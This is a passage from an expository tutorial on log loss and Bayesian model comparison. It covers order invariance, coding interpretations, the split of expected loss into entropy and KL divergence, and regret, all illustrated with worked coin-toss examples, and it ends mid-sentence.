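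We can also express the ranking in money. Suppose a bettor starts with one dollar and, on each toss, splits all their money between heads and tails in proportion to Laplace's forecasts. The bookmaker pays two dollars for each dollar on the winning side. Each toss multiplies the bettor's money by twice the probability forecast for the result, so after ten tosses the bettor has 1024/1320 of a dollar, or 78 cents. This ratio is the Bayes factor for the unknown-bias model against the fair coin. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* mentions this link with gambling as one of two common reasons for using log loss outside the field of minimum description length.

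### The order of the data

Since the unknown-bias model forecasts one toss at a time, its loss might seem to depend on the order of the tosses. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls this "a bit odd" for a predictive interpretation, because many data sets have no natural order. In fact, the individual losses do depend on the order, but the total doesn't. Three tosses are enough to see this:

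- HHT has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.
- THH has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.

In HHT the tail has a high loss because it follows two heads. In THH the tail has a lower loss, but it lowers the forecasts for the two heads. These effects cancel exactly, since the product of the forecasts in either order is the integral of θ²(1 − θ) over the prior. Statisticians call a model exchangeable if it gives every reordering of a data set the same probability. The rule that predicts a tail after every two heads isn't exchangeable. If the tosses are reordered so that all seven heads come first, its loss rises from 2.2 nats to 17.6, while the unknown-bias model's stays at 7.185.

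Other scores don't have this property, even for exchangeable models. Suppose we score each forecast by its squared error, the squared difference between the forecast for heads and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. HHT then scores 0.250 + 0.111 + 0.563 = 0.924 and THH scores 0.250 + 0.444 + 0.250 = 0.944.

Even this small gap can change which model has the lower error. A fair coin has a total squared error of 2.5 on any ten tosses. Laplace's rule has a total of 2.579 on the ten tosses in their actual order, which is worse than the fair coin, but 2.486 if the seven heads come first and then the three tails, which is better. Under squared error, two people with the same model, the same prior and the same tosses could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they took the tosses in different orders.

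Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that, within a broad family of scores, only the log score always avoids this problem. Their theorem covers a generalised kind of Bayesian model, with a loss l(θ, y) that measures how badly the parameter θ accounts for the observation y. Updating multiplies the prior by e^(−wl) and rescales, where w is a positive constant. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the case where w = 1 and l is minus the log likelihood. The score of a forecast is

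$$\ln\int g\big(l(\theta,y)\big)\,p(\theta\mid\text{earlier data})\,d\theta$$

where g is a function that is never negative. Fong and Holmes make three assumptions about it:

- g is continuous.
- g decreases as the loss increases.
- g is coherent, meaning that adding up the scores one observation at a time gives the same total as scoring all the data at once with the summed loss. This has to hold for every prior, every set of parameter values and every number of observations.

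The only function that satisfies all three is g(l) = e^(−wl). For ordinary Bayesian updating, this is the likelihood, and the total score is the log marginal likelihood. The theorem doesn't assume the model is true.

The proof needs only two observations and two parameter values. If the prior puts all its probability on one value, coherence requires g(a)g(b) = g(a + b) for any two losses a and b, and the only continuous decreasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials, e^(−λl). If the prior puts some probability on both values, λ must equal w or 0, and λ = 0 gives every forecast the same score. Fong and Holmes then check that e^(−wl) works for any amount of data and any prior. They also use the order invariance to connect the marginal likelihood with cross-validation, which scores models on held-out data.

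The theorem covers only scores of the form above, so it doesn't show that log loss is the only sensible score. It also requires losses that are never negative, a condition log loss meets for coin tosses but not for densities above 1. The coherence condition matters less when the data have a natural order. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's weather every day has no particular reason to want a score that would be the same if the days were shuffled.

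Dawid and Musio proposed comparing Bayesian models with the Hyvärinen score, which depends on the slope and curvature of the log density. Multiplying the density by an unknown constant doesn't change the score, so it works even with improper priors, for which the marginal likelihood is defined only up to such a constant. *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"* (2015) points out that scoring all the data at once can be inconsistent, meaning that it can fail to find the right model even with unlimited data, while scoring one observation at a time remains consistent. With log loss, scoring all the data at once gives the same total as scoring one observation at a time. *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio* (2015) objects that abandoning the log score sacrifices the coherence of Bayesian inference.

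Language models' predictions change when someone reorders the examples in the prompt, even if the order carries no information. Some researchers have taken this as evidence against these models performing Bayesian inference. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the forecasts are not exactly Bayesian and measure how much log loss the difference adds. They gave Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 zeros and ones and compared the forecasts for the next symbol with the exact Bayesian ones. After they mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into the models' forecasts, the expected extra loss was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model.

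They also prove that averaging the forecasts from different orders can't increase the expected loss compared with choosing one order at random. If one order gives heads a probability of 0.6 and another gives 0.8, the average forecast is 0.7. When heads comes up, the average forecast has a loss of 0.357 nats, while the losses of the two forecasts average 0.367. When tails comes up, the corresponding losses are 1.204 and 1.263. Averaging doesn't change the loss of an exchangeable model, because its forecasts are the same for every order.

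### Log loss as the size of a file

A loss of L bits corresponds to a file of about L bits. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, describe how Shannon turned a probability distribution into a code. List the possible data sets from most to least probable. For each one, add up the probabilities of those above it in the list and write the sum in binary. The codeword is the first few digits after the point, and the number of digits is the log loss in bits, rounded up. For two tosses under the unknown-bias model, with ties in any order, this gives:

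| Tosses | Probability | Log loss in bits | Total probability above it | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 1/3 | 1.58 | 0 | 00 |
| TT | 1/3 | 1.58 | 1/3 | 01 |
| HT | 1/6 | 2.58 | 2/3 | 101 |
| TH | 1/6 | 2.58 | 5/6 | 110 |

No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends. Rounding up adds less than one bit per codeword. If we gave each toss its own codeword, every toss would take at least one bit and we could never compress the file, so it is better to encode the whole sequence at once.

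The ten tosses have a loss of 10.37 bits under the unknown-bias model and exactly 10 bits under the fair-coin model, whose code writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Ten tosses are too few here for learning the bias to reduce the total loss. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the unknown-bias model would need about 886 bits and the fair-coin model 1,000. A code designed for a bias of exactly 0.7 would need 881, but designing it requires knowing the bias in advance.

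The forecasts can also be used to send the file. The sender and receiver start with the same prior and update it after each toss, so the receiver knows which forecast the sender will use to encode the next toss. Barron and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, encoding the tosses one by one takes the same total number of bits as encoding them all together.

Every code also defines a probability distribution. By the Kraft inequality, if a code assigns L bits to each possible data set, the values of 2^(−L) add up to at most 1. A code can therefore give short codewords to only a few data sets, just as a distribution can give high probability to only a few. *A tutorial introduction* illustrates this limit with binary sequences, where any code chosen in advance shortens fewer than one in a million sequences of a given length by more than 20 bits. After seeing a sequence, anyone can write a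 code that shortens it to a single bit, which is the coding equivalent of choosing a coin's bias after the tosses.

Jorma Rissanen used this idea to build the minimum description length principle, which selects the model that gives the shortest code for the data. *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (2010) credits Rissanen and Dawid with independently discovering this kind of sequential prediction, Rissanen for use in coding and Dawid for use in forecasting.

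Rissanen's first codes had two parts, one to name a parameter value and one to encode the data using it. In the earlier model with eleven possible biases, naming one takes 3.46 bits and encoding the ten tosses with a bias of 0.7 takes another 8.81, for a total of 12.27. That model's marginal likelihood, 1/1451, corresponds to only 10.50 bits. The two-part code is longer because it also reserves separate codewords for describing the same tosses with other biases, such as 0.6 or 0.8. Averaging over the biases adds the probabilities of these descriptions together, so it gives a shorter code than picking the best bias whenever more than one bias could have produced the data.

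Minimum description length can also use codes that aren't Bayesian averages. Shtarkov found the code that minimizes the worst-case excess length over the best fit. It divides each data set's best-fit likelihood by the sum of the best-fit likelihoods of all possible data sets. For ten coin tosses, that sum is 4.66, so this code is always 2.22 bits longer than the best fit chosen in hindsight. The code based on the uniform prior is only 1.55 bits longer on the observed tosses but 3.46 bits longer on ten heads in a row. A drawback of Shtarkov's code for forecasting is that we need to know the number of tosses in advance.

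### When a better log loss comes with worse answers

A lower log loss doesn't guarantee better performance on other measures. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) give several examples in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, using log loss on data held out from fitting rather than the marginal likelihood.

In the simplest example from Deshpande and colleagues, the points scatter around the line y = x with Laplace noise, which produces more large errors than normal noise with the same variance. One model has the right line but assumes normal noise. The other assumes Laplace noise but fixes the intercept at 0.45 instead of 0. They fitted both models to 100,000 points and tested them on 395,000 new ones.

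| Model | Average log loss in nats | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Right line, wrong noise | 1.420 | 1.000 |
| Wrong line, right noise | 1.389 | 1.025 |

The second model has better log loss but worse point predictions. Both differences are well outside the margin of error, and more data would not remove them. Log loss scores the whole forecast distribution, so modeling the shape of the noise correctly can make up for a slight error in the line.

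The gap can be much larger. In another example, they generated 100 points from a sine wave with a noise variance of 0.1 and fitted two Gaussian processes. The first recovered the wave, but they had fixed its noise variance at 1.6, sixteen times too high. The second missed the wave and predicted a nearly flat line, with a root mean squared error of 0.737 compared with 0.355. The second had the better held-out loss, although the first would be the better choice for estimating the wave. A normal forecast with a variance of 1.6 has a loss of at least 1.15 nats per point, even if its mean is exactly right. A flat forecast whose variance matches its mean squared error has a loss of about 1.11.

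Log loss can also be a poor guide to whether software has computed a posterior accurately. Most Bayesian software approximates the posterior, and researchers often compare approximations by their held-out loss. Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to 100 points whose noise grew with x, using a model that assumed constant noise. The exact posterior gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07, which excludes zero. Artificially widening the posterior improved the held-out loss, because the wider forecasts covered more of the scattered points. The version with the best loss had an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, so someone who trusted it would conclude that x and y might be unrelated.

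The same thing happened when the model was correct. With ten points from a linear model, some approximations that were too wide had a significantly better held-out loss than the exact posterior. Held-out loss measures how close the forecasts are to the true source of the data, and after ten points the exact posterior's forecasts can still be inaccurate. The parameter values in this example were also unusual under the prior, because the intercept and slope differed by 1 and a difference that large had a prior probability of only about 2.5%. The exact posterior relies on the prior, so when the prior is misleading, a wider posterior can forecast better even though it less accurately represents what the model and data imply about the slope.

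## Splitting the expected log loss into entropy and KL divergence

A forecaster who knows a coin's exact bias still incurs some log loss on every toss, because they can't know which side will come up. The average of this loss is the coin's entropy. A forecaster who uses the wrong probability has a higher average loss, and the increase is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the forecast. The expected log loss of any forecast is therefore the entropy plus the KL divergence.

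The marginal likelihood alone doesn't separate entropy from KL divergence, so a loss of 7.185 nats on ten tosses could come from a good model of an unpredictable coin or a bad model of a predictable one.

### Entropy

Suppose the outcomes have a true distribution P. Its entropy is the expected log loss of someone who forecasts with P itself:

$$H(P)=-\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x)$$

Outcomes with zero probability add nothing to the entropy. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, someone who knows this has a log loss of 0.357 nats on heads and 1.204 on tails, so the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats per toss, or 0.881 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

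Shannon derived this formula from three requirements. The measure should be continuous in the probabilities, it should grow with the number of outcomes when they are all equally likely, and it should not change if we split one choice into stages. He illustrated the last requirement with three outcomes of probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, whose entropy is 1.0114 nats. We could instead choose between the first outcome and the other two (0.6931 nats) and then, half the time, choose between the remaining two with odds of two to one (0.6365 nats). The total is 0.6931 + ½ × 0.6365, which is also 1.0114 nats. Apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets all three requirements. Shannon wrote, however, that his theory didn't need this result and that the real justification for entropy lay in its consequences.

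### The identity

Now let someone forecast with a different distribution, Q. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the KL divergence in 1951:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

To see where it comes from, start with the expected log loss of Q and add and subtract ln P(x) inside the expectation:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_P[-\ln Q(x)]&=\sum_x P(x)\,\big[-\ln Q(x)\big]\\
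&=\sum_x P(x)\,\big[-\ln P(x)+\ln P(x)-\ln Q(x)\big]\\
&=-\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x)+\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\\
&=H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)
\end{aligned}$$

Machine learning researchers call the expected log loss the cross-entropy. Only the KL term depends on the forecast Q, so a better forecast reduces that term and leaves the entropy unchanged.

For a coin with a true bias of 0.7 and a forecaster who thinks it is fair, the KL divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082 nats per toss. The expected loss of 0.693 nats is the sum of the coin's entropy, 0.611 nats, and this divergence. In bits, the split is 1 = 0.881 + 0.119, so learning the true bias would reduce the forecaster's expected loss by only 12%.

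| Forecast for heads | Expected loss per toss in nats | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.950 | 0.339 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The expected losses for the forecasts from 0.3 to 0.9 are a tenth of the total losses for those fixed forecasts on HHTHHTHHTH, because that sequence happens to contain exactly 70% heads.

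KL divergence also measures how fast evidence accumulates. The expected log Bayes factor for P against Q grows by KL(P‖Q) with each independent observation from P. At 0.082 nats per toss, it takes 56 tosses of the 0.7 coin for the expected log Bayes factor to reach ln 100, or 100 to one against a fair coin. This is why ten tosses gave so little evidence.

The divergence is not symmetric. Forecasting a coin with a bias of 0.99 as if it were fair adds 0.637 nats per toss to the expected log loss. Forecasting a fair coin as if its bias were 0.99 adds 1.614, because half the tosses are tails, which the forecast gives a probability of only 0.01. *Divergence and Deviance* (2025) borrows an example from the statistician Richard McElreath, in which a traveller from Earth to Mars is less surprised than a traveller from Mars to Earth, because people from Earth have seen both land and water while Martians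 have seen only dry land.

### Why the extra loss is never negative

The proof needs one fact about logarithms, which is that ln u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = Q(x)/P(x) and summing over the outcomes that can occur under P gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\le\sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}-1\right)=\sum_x Q(x)-1\le 0$$

So the KL divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only if Q(x) = P(x) for every outcome.

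It follows that a forecaster who believes P minimizes their expected log loss only by announcing P. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) describes the effect of a proper rule as "honesty is the best policy". Unlike the earlier derivation for two outcomes, this proof covers any number of them and shows that the minimum is unique.

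Other proper scores split in a similar way, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. Under the Brier score, the "entropy" of the 0.7 coin is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the divergence from a forecast of 0.5 is 0.2² = 0.04, so the expected score is 0.25. The best forecast is 0.7 under every strictly proper score, but these scores can rank wrong forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. For example, log loss ranks 0.5 above 0.88 (a divergence of 0.082 versus 0.115), while the Brier score ranks 0.88 higher (0.032 versus 0.04). Log loss penalizes 0.88 more heavily because that forecast understates the probability of tails.

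### Whole data sets

Nothing in the derivation requires x to be a single toss. Let x be a sequence of n observations, let Pₙ be the true distribution over such sequences, and let Qₙ be the model's marginal likelihood, which also adds up to 1 over all sequences. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\ln p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid M)]=H(P_n)+\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q_n)$$

Ten tosses of the 0.7 coin have an entropy of 6.109 nats. We find the expected loss of the unknown-bias model with a uniform prior by averaging its loss over the possible numbers of heads, weighting each by its probability under the 0.7 coin.

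| Model | Expected loss on ten tosses | Entropy | KL divergence | Actual loss on HHTHHTHHTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of 0.7 | 6.109 | 6.109 | 0 | 6.109 |
| Unknown bias, uniform prior | 6.727 | 6.109 | 0.619 | 7.185 |
| Fair coin | 6.931 | 6.109 | 0.823 | 6.931 |

If the bias really is 0.7, the unknown-bias model's expected log loss is 0.204 nats lower than the fair coin's, although its loss on the observed tosses was 0.254 nats higher. Its average advantage comes from the 38% of cases with eight or more heads, where it does much better. For ten heads in a row, its log loss is 2.398 nats, compared with 6.931 for the fair coin.

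The entropy is the same in every row, so the difference between two models' expected losses equals the difference between their KL divergences. As *Divergence and Deviance* explains, we can therefore compare models without knowing the entropy. Calculating either expected loss exactly still requires knowing P, so *The Lindley paradox* treats the expected loss as something to estimate from data.

The chain rule splits the total KL divergence into one term per observation. The log ratio ln Pₙ/Qₙ is a sum of log ratios, one for each forecast of the next observation. Taking the expectation over that observation first, and then over everything before it, gives

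$$\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\,\big\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\big)\Big]$$

Each term is the expected extra loss on one forecast, so none can be negative. The terms for the unknown-bias model and the 0.7 coin are as follows.

| Toss | Expected extra loss in nats | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.168 |
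| 3 | 0.078 | 0.246 |
| 4 | 0.070 | 0.315 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.619 |

The second forecast is slightly worse on average than the first. If the first toss is heads, the forecast moves to 2/3, which is nearly right, and the extra loss is 0.003. But 30% of the time the first toss is tails, the forecast moves to 1/3, and the extra loss is 0.280. After that the terms shrink as the model learns the bias. ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection* plots the expected loss of each forecast against the number of observations already seen, and notes that the area under this curve is the expected total loss.

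The entropy splits the same way. Shannon showed that the entropy of a pair of outcomes is the entropy of the first plus the average entropy of the second once the first is known. This total is less than the sum of their separate entropies unless the outcomes are independent.

Suppose a coin's first toss is fair and each later toss repeats the previous result with probability 0.9. The coin lands heads half the time in the long run, so it would look fair to someone who only counted heads. Given the previous result, each later toss has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so ten tosses have a total entropy of 3.619 nats. The fair-coin model's log loss is still 6.931 nats, of which 3.313 is now KL divergence.

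### Predictions from inputs

The previous toss of the strange coin works as an input, something the forecaster knows before making the forecast. Many models predict an outcome y from an input x, such as tomorrow's rain from today's pressure readings. For each value of x, the identity holds as before. Averaging over the inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln Q(y\mid x)]=H(Y\mid X)+\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid X)\big)\big]$$

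When the forecaster sees an input x, the lowest possible expected log loss is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the average entropy of the outcome given the input. The best forecast is the true probability of y given x. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) states that, for rain and similar events, no other function of the same inputs has a better expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel also present the converse that a score must be proper if the true conditional probabilities minimise its expected value, whatever the inputs and outcomes.

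Better inputs lower the minimum expected loss. Suppose each toss of the 0.7 coin is really a toss of one of two coins, picked at random with equal probability, one with a bias of 0.9 and the other fair. A forecaster who doesn't know which coin was picked does best by forecasting 0.7, with an expected loss of 0.611 nats. A forecaster who knows can reduce the expected loss to the average of the two coins' entropies, 0.325 and 0.693, which is 0.509 nats.

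The forecaster who always announces 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611 nats whether or not the assistant's choice is available. Without it, all of this loss is entropy. With it, 0.509 nats are entropy and 0.102 are KL divergence, because the forecaster ignored useful information. The unavoidable part of the loss therefore depends on which inputs are available.

Knowing more never raises the entropy on average, but learning a particular input can. For example, learning that the fair coin is being tossed raises the entropy of the next toss from 0.611 to 0.693. Even the result of a casino game has a lower entropy for someone with the right inputs. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2024) mentions that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon used hand-made devices to beat casinos at roulette.

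### One data set can beat the entropy

The identity holds for the expected loss, and the loss on actual tosses can differ from it. A forecaster who correctly gives heads a probability of 0.7 loses 0.357 nats if the coin lands heads and 1.204 if it lands tails, for an expected loss of 0.611 nats, the entropy of one toss. Over ten tosses the entropy is 6.11 nats, but if all ten land heads, which happens 2.8% of the time, the forecaster loses 3.57. The loss over ten tosses is below the entropy in 38% of runs, equal to it in 27% and above it in 35%.

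In that last 35% of runs, those with six heads or fewer, a forecaster who wrongly says 0.5 beats the one who knows the truth. There is a limit to this kind of luck. Under P, the expected value of the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is

$$\sum_x P(x)\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}=\sum_x Q(x)\le 1$$

where the sums cover the outcomes possible under P. A positive quantity with an average of at most 1 can reach 100 at most 1% of the time. So the chance that a wrong model beats the true distribution by 4.6 nats or more is at most 1%, however many observations there are. This only holds for models fixed before the data arrive.

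The average loss varies less with more data. For 1,000 tosses of the 0.7 coin, the true forecaster's average loss is 0.611 nats with a standard deviation of 0.012. Shannon proved more generally that long sequences from a source have an average log loss close to the entropy, apart from a set of sequences with negligible total probability. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 tosses, but nearly all the probability falls on roughly 2⁸⁸¹ of them, where 881 bits is the entropy of the 1,000 tosses. The most probable single sequence, 1,000 heads, almost never occurs and is not among them, since its loss is only 515 bits.

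### Continuous data and the choice of units

The identity still holds for continuous quantities, with integrals in place of sums, but the entropy loses some of its meaning. Suppose heights are normally distributed with a mean of 1.70 metres and a standard deviation of 0.07 metres, and a forecaster has the right standard deviation but puts the mean at 1.75 metres.

| Unit | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected log loss |
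|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | −1.240 | 0.255 | −0.985 |
| Centimetres | 3.365 | 0.255 | 3.620 |

Switching from metres to centimetres spreads the same probability over a range of numbers a hundred times wider, so every density is a hundred times lower. This raises the log loss of each observation by ln 100 = 4.605 nats. The KL divergence doesn't change, because it depends on the ratio of two densities and the factor of 100 cancels.

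Shannon warned that the continuous measure of entropy is "relative to the coordinate system" (quoted in Ellerman, 2020, *Extending Shannon entropy to continuous variables*). The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Differential entropy*, the usual name for the continuous version, includes the same caution. A negative entropy only means that densities are mostly above 1 in the chosen unit.

Rounded heights are discrete, so they have an ordinary entropy. It is about 3.365 nats for heights recorded to the nearest centimetre, which matches the figure in the table, and about 5.667 nats for heights recorded to the nearest millimetre. Each extra decimal place raises the lowest possible expected log loss by 2.303 nats, without limit, because more digits are harder to predict.

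Changes of scale that aren't just a change of unit, such as replacing heights by their logarithms, add an amount to the loss that varies with the outcome but is the same for every forecast. *Proper local scoring rules* notes that two scores that differ only by a function of the outcome have the same divergence. Bayes factors therefore don't depend on the choice of unit. But a log loss of −0.985 for one model in metres and 3.620 for another in centimetres could describe equally good forecasts, so anyone comparing losses from different publications needs to check the units first.

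### What is P?

So far P has been the true distribution, as if each coin had its own fixed probability of heads. Höltgen and Williamson accept this as a useful idealisation for gambling devices, whose frequencies stay stable, but argue that it fails for predictions about people. In one of their examples, about credit default, only three people in the whole population have a certain very favourable profile, and two of them default. It would be odd to insist that the true default probability for that profile is 2/3, when one more person with that profile could change the fraction a lot.

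The choice of the population P matters too, and the data don't determine which years define it. In one comparison using US income data, one set of models was trained on 2017 alone and another on 2014 to 2017. Overall accuracy on the 2018 data was about the same, but for the well-tuned models around 10% of the individual predictions differed by at least 10%.

The conditional entropy depends on which attributes we condition on. A person's risk of lung cancer, for example, depends on whether we group people by age, country, smoking or all of these, and with enough attributes each group contains one person. That person either gets the disease or doesn't, so the entropy given all those attributes is zero. Zero is then a lower bound on the expected log loss, but no forecaster could use it, because there is no earlier record of anyone with the same attributes.

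Höltgen and Williamson propose working with actual finite populations instead. The identity still holds, because it follows from algebra for any distribution P, including a table of the shares in a population. The entropy is then a property of that table and depends on which attributes someone chose to record.

#### P as a person's own beliefs

Philip Dawid, whose prequential approach we discussed earlier, rejects the idea of data-generating processes. "I think there's just data", he says in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023). He follows the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who saw probability as part of a person's description of the world and not of the world itself.

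On this view, P represents the forecaster's own beliefs. The entropy is the loss they expect from forecasting with P, and the KL divergence is the extra loss they expect for someone who forecasts with Q. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) describes a version from the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, who treat announcing a forecast as a decision and the score as its loss.

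Two people can each expect a lower log loss than the other. Ann believes the unknown-bias model, so her P for ten tosses is its marginal likelihood. She expects to lose 5.854 nats and expects Bob, who is sure the coin is fair, to lose 1.08 more than she does. Bob expects to lose 6.931 nats and expects Ann to lose 0.52 more than he does. Both use the identity correctly. On the observed tosses Bob loses exactly the 6.931 he expected, while Ann loses 7.185, 1.33 more than she expected.

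Beliefs can still be criticized on this view. Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, stresses that "subjective" doesn't mean that anything goes, and that a person should use everything they know and aim to describe the world well. Log loss offers one test of this. Someone whose actual loss is consistently well above the loss they expected has reason to doubt their P.

#### Regret instead of P

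Dawid thinks the right philosophical approach is to go further and drop probability from the data entirely, so that a forecasting method has to work on any sequence at all. *Point Prediction for Streaming Data* (2024) takes this approach, with outcomes that can follow "no rule, probabilistic or otherwise". Without P there is no entropy to subtract, so researchers compare the forecaster with the best member of some class of forecasters, chosen in hindsight. *Online Prediction For Streaming Observational Data* (2025) defines the forecaster's regret as the loss beyond that of the best expert:

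$$\text{regret}(x)=-\ln Q(x)-\min_\theta\big[-\ln p(x\mid\theta)\big]=\ln\frac{\max_\theta p(x\mid\theta)}{Q(x)}$$

The unknown-bias model's regret on HHTHHTHHTH, relative to the class of all fixed biases, is the gap of 1.077 nats we found earlier. Its worst regret on ten tosses is ln 11 = 2.398 nats, which occurs when the tosses are all heads or all tails.

Shtarkov's code has a regret of ln 4.66 = 1.539 on every sequence, where 4.66 is S, the sum of the best-fit likelihoods M(x) over all sequences. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) proves that no forecaster can guarantee a lower regret. If a forecaster had a regret below ln S on every sequence, its probability Q(x) would be greater than M(x)/S for every sequence x. Since the values of M(x)/S add up to 1, the values of Q(x) would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

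If one of the fixed biases is the true one, the best bias in hindsight does at least as well as the true bias on every sequence, so the worst-case regret is an upper limit on the KL divergence. The unknown-bias model's expected extra loss over ten tosses is therefore at most 2.398 nats, whatever the coin's true bias. It equals 2.398 nats for a coin that always lands the same way up, and is only 0.619 nats for a coin with a bias of 0.7.

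Without P, a forecaster can have low regret and still forecast badly. On HTHTHTHTHT, the unknown-bias model has a loss of 7.927 nats but a regret of only 0.996, which is lower than its regret on the original tosses. A forecaster who noticed the alternation would have a far lower loss than either the model or the best fixed bias. Enlarging the class helps. *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (2024) extends the Shtarkov sum to forecasters who receive inputs, which could include the previous toss. But regret is still measured against a chosen class, and Höltgen and Williamson conclude that without some assumption about the future, nobody can say how good forecasts will be in absolute terms.

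## Two sources of excess loss: learning the parameters and a wrong model

A model's expected log loss exceeds the entropy of the data by a KL divergence, and this excess loss has two possible causes. The model may have no parameter value that matches the source of the data. Even if it has one, it makes its early forecasts before there is enough data to identify that value. When a coin's true bias is 0.7, the fair-coin model's excess loss comes entirely from its wrong bias, and the unknown-bias model's comes entirely from learning the bias.

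### Splitting the KL divergence

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution P. Among the model's parameter values, let θ* be the nearest to P, meaning the one with the smallest KL(P‖p_θ). For any data set x of n observations, we can insert the likelihood at θ* into the log ratio of the true probability to the marginal likelihood:

$$\ln\frac{P_n(x)}{Q_n(x)}=\ln\frac{P_n(x)}{p(x\mid\theta^*)}+\ln\frac{p(x\mid\theta^*)}{Q_n(x)}$$

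Taking the expectation under P gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_n\|Q_n)=\underbrace{n\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|p_{\theta^*})}_{\text{wrong-model cost}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\ln\frac{p(x\mid\theta^*)}{Q_n(x)}\Big]}_{\text{learning cost}}$$

The excess loss from a wrong model grows in proportion to the number of observations, because even a forecaster who knew θ* from the start would incur it on every one. The excess loss from learning the parameters is the expected extra loss relative to that forecaster. If the model contains P, the wrong-model loss is zero and the learning loss is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. The learning loss can be negative when the model is misspecified.

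### A finite list of hypotheses

The learning cost is easiest to bound when the model is a list of hypotheses p₁, p₂, … with prior weights w₁, w₂, …. The marginal likelihood is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$Q(x)=\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)\ \ge\ w_k\,p_k(x)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\ln Q(x)\le-\ln p_k(x)+\ln\frac1{w_k}$$

The mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most the negative log of that hypothesis's prior weight. This holds for any data set of any length, whatever produced it. The list can be infinite, a case that Lattimore and Hutter (2014) call trivial to bound in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*.

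For the factory that makes fair coins and 0.7 coins in equal numbers, the limit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. On HHTHHTHHTH the two-coin model loses 6.438 nats, which is 0.329 more than the 0.7 coin and 0.494 less than the fair one. Bayes' rule gives the gap exactly. The posterior probability of hypothesis k is w_k p_k(x)/Q(x), so

$$-\ln Q(x)-\big[-\ln p_k(x)\big]=\ln\frac{\text{posterior probability of }k}{w_k}$$

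For the 0.7 coin this is ln(0.695/0.5) = 0.329. The gap gets close to its limit of 0.693 only when the data make it nearly certain which coin it is.

A model can include many hypotheses with little excess loss. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, it loses at most 13.8 nats more than the best of them, or 0.0014 nats per toss over 10,000 tosses. Putting half of the prior on one hypothesis and splitting the rest equally lowers the limit for that hypothesis to 0.693 nats and raises it for the others to only 14.5.

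### Smooth parameters

The bound for the unknown-bias model is infinite, because a uniform prior gives each bias a probability of zero and ln(1/0) is infinite. But n tosses are too few to distinguish biases much closer together than 1/√n, so the forecaster doesn't need the exact value. Lattimore and Hutter use this to explain how the excess loss grows. Near the true value θ, the likelihood is roughly constant over a region about 1/√n wide, and the prior gives that region a probability of about w(θ)/√n, where w is the prior density. Treating the region as a single hypothesis gives an excess loss of about ln(1/w(θ)) + ½ ln n. With d parameters, the region is a d-dimensional cube of volume about n^(−d/2), and the excess loss grows like (d/2) ln n.

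Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, worked out the constant as well. If the model contains the true distribution, the learning cost is

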